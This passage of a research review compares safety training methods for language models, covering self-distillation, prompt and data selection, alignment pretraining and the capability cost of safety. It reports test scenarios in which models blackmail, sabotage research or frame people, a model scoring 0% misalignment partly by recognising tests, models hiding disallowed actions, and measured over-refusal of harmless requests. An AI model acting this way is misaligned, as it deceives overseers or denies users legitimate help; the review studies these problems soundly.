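The safety tax was 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and only 0.4 with OPSA, but the 0.4 combines losses in mathematics with gains in programming. OPSA lowered the average score on MATH-500 by 3.7 points and raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, by 3.4. There is no obvious reason for safety training to improve programming, so the gain may be noise or a side effect of changes in how the models format their answers. The mathematics results are probably the better guide. ThinkSafe lost 5.2 points in mathematics, so OPSA still did better, but by a smaller margin. OPSA's loss was much larger than average on Qwen3-0.6B, whose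 MATH-500 score fell from 75.7% to 64.1%.

OPSA's safety advantage over ThinkSafe also shrank as models grew. On a score that combines harmful responses and over-refusal, OPSA led by 5.5 points on Qwen3-0.6B, 3.1 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.3 on Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal was sometimes worse with OPSA. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of WildBenign prompts after OPSA and 7.6% after ThinkSafe.

With a tenth of the prompts, OPSA led ThinkSafe by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on R1-Distill-1.5B, so it could reduce the fixed work of collecting and labelling prompts.

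OPSA's resistance to attacks fits the finding about early tokens. An attack that starts the model's reasoning with a promise to help never succeeded against the OPSA versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. But PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

### Training on 2% of the tokens

OPSA still trains on every token, although a few carry most of the safety signal. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the other tokens can make training worse.

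Part of the problem is that the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote. Liu and colleagues had an untrained student start a response to a harmful request, let the teacher finish it, and measured how often the result was safe. This rate, called the teacher rescue rate, dropped steeply as the student's part got longer. Even a model instructed to refuse often continues a harmful answer that is well under way, and its probabilities are then a poor training signal.

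Differences in style between student and teacher also dilute the safety signal. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between the two models, and 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. In one example, the teacher preferred "handle" where the student wrote "approach". Ordinary distillation copies such preferences along with the refusals.

EOPSA therefore limits the length of rollouts and filters their tokens. Every 50 steps, it sets the limit to the longest of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of responses. In the run Liu and colleagues describe, the limit started at 128 and rose to 1,024 at step 50.

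The filter compares the student's most likely next token with the teacher's. It keeps a position if the teacher's token marks a turn away from the task ("But" where the student has "First") or a shift from doing the task to examining it ("check" where the student has "make"), or if either token is a word such as "illegal" or "refuse". GPT-4o builds a dictionary of these words for each model family before training, so the filter only looks tokens up. On 600 test positions, the dictionary agreed with the majority of three human annotators on whether a token was relevant to safety 95% of the time.

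The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training method | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score | Tokens trained on per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8 | – |
| GRPO | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0 | 934 |
| Plain self-distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 654 |
| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9 | 797 |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 | 7 |

Most of the gain over plain self-distillation came from the filter, which on its own raised safety from 83.5% to 89.2%. Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on fewer tokens would be enough by itself. With rollouts fixed at 128 tokens, training on every token gave 84.2% safety, a random 2% gave 80.4%, the 2% with the largest divergence gave 85.3%, and tokens from the dictionary gave 90.0%. The choice of tokens mattered far more than their number. Training only on tokens where the teacher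 switched to examining the request gave 89.3%, though there was fewer than one such token for every two rollouts.

Over-refusal remained a problem for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which handled 96.1% of harmful requests safely after EOPSA but refused 14.6% of harmless ones, up from 1.4%. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both scored above 99% on safety and lost only 0.5 and 0.3 points on reasoning, while over-refusal rose from about 1.5% to about 7%. Liu and colleagues compared these larger models only with the same models before EOPSA, so there is no evidence that EOPSA beats other methods at that size.

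### When the teacher is too cautious

A set of written principles, often called a constitution, can replace a direct order to refuse. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text, using plain self-distillation with a constitution given to the teacher. The model became much safer, but its answers became short, repetitive and less helpful.

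Wen and colleagues trace this collapse to the teacher, which writes shorter and more cautious answers when the constitution is in its context. The student copies these answers, and reverse KL makes the problem worse. Suppose the teacher gives equal probability to a token that starts a bare refusal and one that starts an explanation, while the student gives 99% to the bare refusal. The reverse KL is 0.64, and it can never exceed 0.69, even if the student's probability for the explanation falls to zero. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. It is 1.61 here, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for the explanation approaches zero.

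Forward KL has had mixed results. When Wen and colleagues added some forward KL, the model stayed helpful but lost most of the safety gain. Liu and colleagues, however, got their best results with it. Fu and colleagues found that it reduced harmful responses but raised over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3% on Qwen3-0.6B, so they used an equal mix of forward and reverse KL.

Wen and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. A constitution mainly marks out what to avoid, so it pushes the model away from unsafe responses without pulling it towards a particular good one. If *F* is the strength of that push and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions for expressiveness and for safety violations, the resulting change in expressiveness is roughly

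$$v_H \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2} \, F$$

The loss is 0.67*F* at ρ = −0.5 and zero at a right angle. As in Young's account of the safety tax, the loss depends on an angle, but here the geometry is an assumption about the model's internal representations.

Their remedy, COPSD, fine-tunes the teacher before distillation. On general prompts, the teacher learns to keep the original model's answers even with the constitution in its context. On safety prompts, it learns from answers that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B wrote under the constitution. The original model first rewrites these answers in its own style, and Wen and colleagues then sample the rewrites so that their lengths match those of its usual answers. The table compares the results on Qwen3-VL-4B. In the first two rows, 50% means judges rated the trained and original models equally.

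| Measure | Original | Plain self-distillation | GRPO | COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on safety (BeaverTails-V) | 50.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 77.8% |
| Wins on helpfulness (BeaverTails-V) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.7% | 81.3% |
| Safety score (VLGuard) | 70.4% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.1% |
| Harmless requests answered (VLGuard) | 95.0% | 96.6% | 51.8% | 94.8% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 74.8% | 71.1% | 57.3% | 72.7% |

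COPSD preserved far more capability than GRPO, but it was less safe on VLGuard than either alternative. The helpfulness results also need caution because the judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-235B, were among the models that supplied training answers and may have favoured answers like their own. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether an object with an anarchy symbol on it could promote drug use. The original model correctly answers no. The COPSD model can't tell whether the object is a drug and recommends calling poison control. Wen and colleagues present this as the better response.

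The model trained with plain self-distillation answered slightly more harmless requests on VLGuard than the original model did, even though its helpfulness had collapsed. A test that only counts refusals would have missed the damage. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also used a written policy and reverse KL, but without a specially trained teacher. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut harmful responses from 31.5% to 7.0%. The model's capability score rose slightly, and it still answered 88.8% of harmless test prompts, down from 94.4% before training. These measures could miss a similar loss of helpfulness, because the capability tests covered knowledge, science and mathematics, where a short answer can score as well as a full one.

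### What the compute comparisons leave out

Fu and colleagues matched the prompts and the number of passes through them, but not the compute. They report the number of GPUs but not the running times. By the usual estimate, generating a token or running the teacher over it takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. OPSA does all three on each of three passes, so it uses about 30 operations per parameter for each response token. ThinkSafe generates its responses once and trains on them three times, which takes about 20. Even before allowing for how slowly models generate text, OPSA used roughly 50% more compute, which could explain some of its lead.

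The comparison between EOPSA and plain self-distillation is more convincing. Both used the same data and hardware and ran for 200 steps of 32 rollouts. EOPSA got better results with 49% less rollout time and 28% less training time, so extra compute doesn't explain its advantage. It trained on 99% fewer tokens, but training time fell by much less because the student and the teacher still have to process the whole rollout. These times don't seem to include building the dictionary or checking the rescue rate, which requires the teacher to complete partial test responses of three different lengths.

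Liu and colleagues also report that EOPSA takes 94% less rollout time and 97% less training time than OPSA. Most of that difference comes from the amount of data, since OPSA's official settings use 120,000 rollouts and EOPSA used 6,400. OPSA also worked well with a tenth of its prompts, so a developer could probably get much of the same reduction just by running OPSA for less time.

COPSD used far more compute. Fine-tuning the teacher took 8 GPUs for 3 hours, and distillation took 16 GPUs for about 26 hours, or roughly 440 GPU-hours in total. Half of the 16 GPUs only computed rewards. GRPO used the same number of rollouts per prompt, so the two are fairly comparable in that respect. The total excludes the compute for generating the frontier models' answers and for the judging needed to select them.

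A budget of generated tokens, which Singh and colleagues used alongside GPU time, would leave out teacher passes because a teacher generates no text while scoring a rollout. Small differences between methods are also uncertain, because Fu and colleagues trained with a single random seed. The error ranges in *EOPSA* come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

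### Finding a teacher for harder problems

Self-distillation works only if an instruction is enough to bring out the right behaviour. Refusal is a favourable case because these models can already refuse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that OPSA may help less if earlier training has overwritten that ability. More generally, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that for distillation to work, the teacher has to reason in a way compatible with the student's and offer abilities the student doesn't have.

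Those conditions are harder to meet in capability training. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested mathematics and coding on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation helped only in narrow circumstances. In others, it made responses longer without benefit or caused the model's behaviour to collapse. An instruction can make a model refuse, but it can't supply mathematics the model never learned. Self-distillation may therefore make simple safety training cheaper relative to capability training.

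Many safety problems are harder than refusing an openly harmful request. For example, the right answer may depend on how a picture changes the meaning of a question. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) warns that a wrong interpretation in the teacher's context could systematically teach the student the wrong safety boundary. An agent might cause harm only after a long stretch of ordinary work. The decisive tokens then come far from the start, and the teacher may be unable to change course. For deception or sabotage, a developer may have no reliable way to label the training examples. The flip rate, the rescue rate and the final safety scores all depend on a classifier such as Llama Guard, so they would not reveal harm that the classifier doesn't recognise.

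If a good classifier exists, a developer can use the flip rate as an early check that requires no training. If no instruction has a high flip rate, the developer needs a better teacher. Wen and colleagues improved their teacher with answers from much stronger models, but a company training the most capable model has no stronger model to use.

Another option is to try to improve the teacher along with the student. Students trained with EOPSA became safer than their own teachers on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the original teacher's safety doesn't strictly limit the student's. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps, without the token filter or the length limit. Safety on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5 to 55.4, more than tripling the safety tax.

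## Choosing data and prompts for safety training

All the methods so far need either prompts on which the model sometimes misbehaves or examples of better behaviour. Choosing these well can cut the training needed for a given safety gain by a factor of ten or more. But the safety gain may hold only in situations like the ones the developer chose.

### Why rare failures take so many rollouts

With a pass-or-fail safety grader, only mixed groups, which contain both safe and unsafe rollouts, teach GRPO anything. If the model fails at a rate *p* and each group has *g* rollouts, the share of mixed groups is

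$$1 - (1-p)^g - p^g$$

The table gives the results for groups of eight.

| Failure rate | Groups with both outcomes | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 8.3% | 50% | 16 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) derives the threshold in the third row for rare successes. The formula is symmetric, so it applies equally to rare failures. When the failure rate is below 8.3%, most groups of eight provide no learning signal.

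Larger groups don't solve the problem, because group size doesn't change how often rollouts are unsafe. At a 1% failure rate, 47% of groups of 64 contain both safe and unsafe rollouts, but each such mixed group takes an average of 135 rollouts to get, compared with 104 for the smaller groups.

The signal is also noisy. At a 1% failure rate, about 97% of the mixed groups of eight contain a single unsafe rollout. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, while each safe one gets +0.38. The model then learns what to avoid from one example. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) makes the same point about rare successes.

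Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward are common in capability training too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a GRPO run on MATH problems in which 59% of training steps had no variation in reward. In safety training, mixed groups become rarer as the model improves, because each time the failure rate drops tenfold, it takes about ten times as many rollouts to get one mixed group.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also leave too little variety in a model's answers. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same examples, then gave every version the same GRPO training. The most fine-tuned version started with the highest success rate on a single attempt (18.7%, against 15.1% for the least fine-tuned). But at its best point during GRPO, it solved only 48% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 81% for the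 least fine-tuned version. A larger model that started with success rates of 35–41% did not show this reversal. Heavy fine-tuning on safe answers might cause a similar problem for a later safety reward, although Aphale and Liu tested only programming.

### Prompts that provoke failures

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends either a graded reward or an algorithm that rejects groups of responses with identical rewards. In safety training, though, graded rewards can amplify trivial differences between responses, and generating the rejected groups still uses compute.

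Another option is to train on prompts where the model fails more often. Prompt selection in mathematics raised accuracy by less than two points, but safety training has more to gain because failure rates start so low. Using prompts with a 50% failure rate instead of 1% cuts the rollouts needed per mixed group (one with both passes and failures) by a factor of 13.

How a developer can get more mixed groups depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If the model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, selecting prompts won't help, and the developer has to write harder ones, for instance by adding known attacks. If it fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others, the average is still 1%, but only 2% of groups are mixed. Training on just those 2% of prompts then takes about one-fiftieth as many rollouts per mixed group. Finding them also takes some compute, because the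 developer has to test or score the candidates first.

Selected prompts misrepresent ordinary use. Suppose 2% of real prompts are harmful requests and the model complies with half of them. The developer trains on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and the model learns to refuse every harmful request along with 3% of the harmless ones. Its error rate falls from 25% to 1.5% on the training mix but rises from 1% to 2.9% in ordinary use, where almost all prompts are harmless. The new errors are needless refusals, which may be acceptable in exchange for stopping the unsafe answers, but the training results don't show that errors in ordinary use have increased.

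The developer could correct for this by weighting each prompt by how common it is in real use. In the example, harmful prompts would get a weight of 0.04 and harmless ones 1.96, but this would remove most of the extra safety signal. It is probably better to keep the selected prompts, penalise refusals of harmless ones, and measure both kinds of error on an unselected sample.

### Teaching a model to give advice

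With supervised examples, the developer chooses the answers as well as the prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several such datasets at Anthropic. Its main test puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

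The first training data closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and a filter kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the failure rate only to 15%.

For the next version, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction while generating the answers and removed it before training. The most effective one told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception. The assistant behaved safely in both versions, but with the instruction it more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice. That difference brought the failure rate down to about 3%. (The reasoning was in the visible answer, because the datasets had no separate hidden thinking.)

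The advice dataset was much less like the test. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice, without acting or using tools.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, safe answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
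| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched a dataset 28 times its size. Kutasov and colleagues give its failure rate as zero in their introduction, but a later comparison implies about 1%. The model trained on the advice set also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on either size of the test-like set with ethical reasoning. This is the stronger result because neither dataset targeted that assessment.

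### Fewer tokens, more work per token

The 28-fold saving in training tokens overstates the saving in cost, because the advice set took extra work to produce. Claude drafted scenarios from sections of Anthropic's constitution for the model, reviewed and rewrote the prompts, generated answers under an added instruction, and then rewrote each answer using the relevant section as a reference. Without the final rewriting of answers, the failure rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out the prompt rewriting raised the failure rate only to 2%. The dataset's efficiency therefore came mostly from the extra work on the answers.

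Counting both data generation and training, the larger test-like set would take roughly 3.4 times as much compute as the advice set. This assumes the advice pipeline processes 30 tokens for every token it keeps, including drafts, reviews and repeated readings of the constitution. That ratio is invented. At two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it, the advice set needs about 198 million operations per parameter. The test-like set needs about 680 million if the model generates each token once.

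Both amounts are small for a company that trains models on hundreds of billions of tokens. Finding a good dataset probably takes more resources. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants as one of the most important parts of the work, and each variant needs its own training run and evaluation. A small dataset makes those trials faster. A developer can also reuse the pipeline for later models.

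Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, automated the search for training data. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The figure of 2,400 leaves out the work of the search, which took about 60 hours and tested more than 50 datasets. The search also optimised the score on that same audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

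### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later training undoes what a small dataset teaches. They started reinforcement learning from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had first trained on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, and two of those had also trained on high-quality conversations about harmlessness or the model's values. The versions with better initial training kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning.

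This is encouraging, but the test didn't isolate the effect of the advice data, and the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. A long run that rewarded only correct code or completed tasks would be a harder test of whether the effects of the earlier training last.

Varied prompts also helped during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more complicated background instructions to existing chat prompts with harmful requests, leaving the requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet it improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The gain was small, but the change takes little work because the requests already exist.

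### Rewriting examples in the model's own words

*Teaching Claude Why* reports no capability scores in its main results, so the safety tax of the advice data is unknown. Xie and colleagues measured large losses from ordinary safety fine-tuning. They suspected that safety examples damage reasoning because another model or a person wrote them, in a style very different from that of the model being trained.

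In distribution-grounded refinement, the model restates each example before it is trained on it. It puts the reasoning into its own words using one prompt and the final answer using another. A filter replaces a rewrite with the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on three safety datasets.

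| Training data | Reasoning accuracy, original | Reasoning accuracy, rewritten | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting removed 77% of the safety tax with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and only 20% with STAR-1. The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points are large. Safety was mostly unchanged, except that safe responses to one set of attacks fell from 98.8% to 91.2% with DirectRefusal. None of the safety tests counted refusals of harmless requests.

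Xie and colleagues also found that using more of the original examples moved the model further from its starting point and lowered its reasoning scores. Replacing them with rewritten examples had the opposite effect. This supports their explanation, although rewriting may change an example's content and length as well as its style.

This adds the compute for one round of rewriting. A new model with a different style would need its own round, so the data is less reusable than an ordinary safety dataset. But the datasets can probably be small, because Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They take this as a sign that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which fits the self-distillation results.

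### Moving safety data into pretraining

Developers usually add safety examples after pretraining, when the model has already trained on a lot of text about badly behaved AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether better examples during pretraining would help. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the data was synthetic articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

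The test offers two actions in each scenario, one of them misaligned. Before any post-training, the ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents picked it 9% of the time. The added documents included thousands about scenarios similar to each of these questions, so results on questions with no matching documents are more informative. On those questions, the added documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the rate to 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

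The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between pairs of answers. When they were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time. But the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training that targeted those behaviors might have removed much of the difference. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

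A developer can use this method without restarting pretraining. Adding the documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. A full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs, which implies roughly 36 hours for the final stage. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar idea, model spec midtraining, in which a model first learns the content of a document about its intended behaviour and then generalises better from later alignment training.

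Generating the documents can take more compute than training on them. Some were written by 32-billion-parameter models, which use about 64 billion operations per token, while training the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 41 billion per token. Training a much larger model on the same documents would take more compute than generating them.

Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by four points, from 49% to 45%, when the documents were included throughout pretraining, and by two points when they were added late. Tice and colleagues call this a "minimal" safety tax, but some individual benchmarks fell further. With late documents, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53% to 47%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a fifth of its advantage over chance. Each model was trained only once, so part of the difference may be noise.

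### When success on a test doesn't transfer

Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to hide disallowed actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

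Lindsey's statement is a general judgement rather than a controlled comparison, and it doesn't contradict the advice result. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that the data most like their test generalised badly, and they warn that their tests may miss situations in which a model would act harmfully. Together, the two accounts suggest that data which transfers well exists but is hard to recognise in advance.

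Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Training on test-like dilemmas may have helped the model recognise the tests, but this experiment can't establish the cause.

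Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of ten equally common kinds of situation, and a developer's test covers one of them. Training that fixes the behavior only in that kind of situation lowers the measured rate to zero but the average across all ten only to 18%. Each point of real improvement then costs ten times as much as the test results imply. The developer also has to pay for a new test, because the old one can no longer detect the problem.

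Testing on several different benchmarks reduces this risk. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods, the methods optimised against a single benchmark did not generalise. With three to five varied benchmarks for each of ten kinds of failure, the best method improved results on an unseen benchmark for every kind, and the gains carried over to larger models.

Those methods may still have reduced capability. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The search was supposed to reject methods that did this, but with only 200 test prompts it couldn't reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the safety gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer might have to repeat the safety training after each such run.

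## Measuring how much capability is lost for a gain in safety

Most of the experiments so far compare a model before and after one round of safety training. A developer deciding how much safety to train for needs more than this one comparison, because each further gain in safety tends to reduce capability more than the last. An empirical frontier, which estimates the Pareto frontier from many trained models, shows how quickly the loss grows.

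### Drawing a frontier from trained models

To estimate the frontier between safety and capability, a developer runs a training method several times from the same starting model and changes only the weight on the safety reward. Every run gets the same total compute, including what the graders and discarded rollouts use. The developer then measures safety, capability and over-refusal on prompts outside the training data. The developer measures over-refusal separately because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. After dropping every model that another one beats on all three measures, the developer is left with models that approximate the frontier.

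Random variation makes the frontier between capability and safety look better than it is, because models reach it partly by chance. Repeating those models' training runs with new seeds corrects for this. Checkpoints from a single run are a poor substitute for separate runs because later checkpoints have used more compute.

Here is an invented example with two methods and two safety weights each.

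| Method | Lower safety weight | Higher safety weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | safety 80, accuracy 60 | safety 90, accuracy 52 |
| B | safety 85, accuracy 58 | safety 92, accuracy 50 |

A developer could reach any point on the straight line between a method's two models by picking one of them at random for each prompt, so the method can do at least as well as the line. At a safety score of 85, A's line gives an accuracy of 56 and B gives 58. At 90, A gives 52 and B's line gives 52.3. B is more accurate over that whole range, but it loses about 1.14 points of accuracy per point of safety, compared with 0.8 for A. If both lines continued, they would cross at about 90.8, and A would be more accurate above that.

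A developer can use the height of the curve to choose a method for a given safety target, and its slope, the shadow price, to find how much capability the next point of safety will take. B reduces the total capability lost at 85 but increases the loss for the next point.

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training gives more points on the tradeoff between safety and capability for less compute, because one run yields many blends. Young credits Lin and colleagues (2024) with tracing frontiers between alignment reward and task performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model averaging did best among the methods Lin and colleagues tried, although a slight loss remained. Their work covered reinforcement learning from human feedback in general. The studies of safety training in reasoning models mostly report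 isolated points.

### Two points from one reasoning model

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason, in two separate runs. Each run made five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One used DirectRefusal, whose examples pair a short, fixed piece of reasoning with a refusal, and the other used SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning. Accuracy in the table is the average score on AIME24, GPQA and MATH-500.

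| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

DirectRefusal lost more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lost 0.24 points of accuracy for each point of reduction in harmful answers. From SafeChain's result to DirectRefusal's, accuracy fell by 0.79 points for each further point of reduction. The increase is consistent with a frontier, along which each further gain in safety loses more accuracy, but it isn't strong evidence of one because the two results come from different datasets and nobody varied the amount of safety training within either. DirectRefusal may be a poor method that leaves the model far less accurate than it could be at the same level of safety.

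Some evidence supports that reading. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4% while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost capability without gaining safety, so it can't be on the frontier. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only one point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that familiar text does less damage. The later success of rewriting examples in a model's own words fits this explanation. Short reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the problem with DirectRefusal either, since Xie and colleagues cite a study in which shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

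Training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight H200 GPUs, or about 1.3 and 2 GPU-hours. The compute was negligible compared with a 31-point loss in accuracy. Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning loses less capability than supervised fine-tuning, using the same prompts for both, from a set of about 1,000 called STAR-1. The fine-tuned models learned from STAR-1's written answers, while the reinforcement learning models wrote their own answers, which an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored. In the table, safety is the share of risky requests refused on AIR-Bench, and reasoning is the average score on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, AIME24 and AIME25.

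| Training | R1-Distill-7B, safety | R1-Distill-7B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, safety | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5% | 40% | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuning, R2D-R1 data | 41% | 50.6% | 43% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuning, SafeChain data | 25% | 52.7% | 29% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuning, STAR-1 data | 59% | 54.5% | 51% | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 55.9% | 58% | 68.5% |

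Reinforcement learning scored best on both measures with both models, but fine-tuning on STAR-1 didn't lower the reasoning average either. The choice of dataset changed that average by up to 8 points, while switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning on the same prompts changed it by at most 1.4 points. With Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning lost 1.2 points on GPQA Diamond, while fine-tuning on STAR-1 gained slightly.

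Jia and colleagues base their explanation on the 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty about its next token after words such as "wait" and "but", where it may change course. On mathematics problems, fine-tuning lowered this uncertainty from 3.12 to 2.73 bits, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.00. They conclude that fine-tuning restricts exploration and so damages reasoning. However, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on AIME24, so fine-tuning did not damage its performance on those problems.

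The comparison also leaves out compute and over-refusal. Reinforcement learning requires generating every response and scoring it with the reward model, so it probably used far more compute than five passes through a small dataset. Since AIR-Bench rewards refusals, a model that refused more requests in general would score higher on it.

### Adding capability to a safe model

The opposite experiment starts with a safer model, trains it for capability, and measures how much safety it loses. It doesn't measure the safety tax, but it is easy to confuse with experiments that do, because both produce a safety score and a capability score.

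Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a math answer or code is correct. They tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

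The results behind the average differ by starting model. On BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five sets, reinforcement learning improved the safety of only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time before training. Every other model became slightly less safe, including all three that started from instruction-tuned versions, which were the safest before training. The capability gains also varied widely, as the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct show.

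| Training | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | AIME24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of AIME problems solved by one out of 30, while fine-tuning raised it by 12 or 14. A model that has barely changed should keep most of its safety. To compare the methods' safety at the same gain in capability, a developer would have to stop the fine-tuning early or run the reinforcement learning for much longer.

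Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little damage. The best policy under a drift penalty again reweights the starting model, giving each possible line of reasoning the weight *w* = exp(*g*/β), where *g* is its chance of success and β is the strength of the penalty. If *s* is the chance that a line of reasoning is safe, the resulting change in safety is

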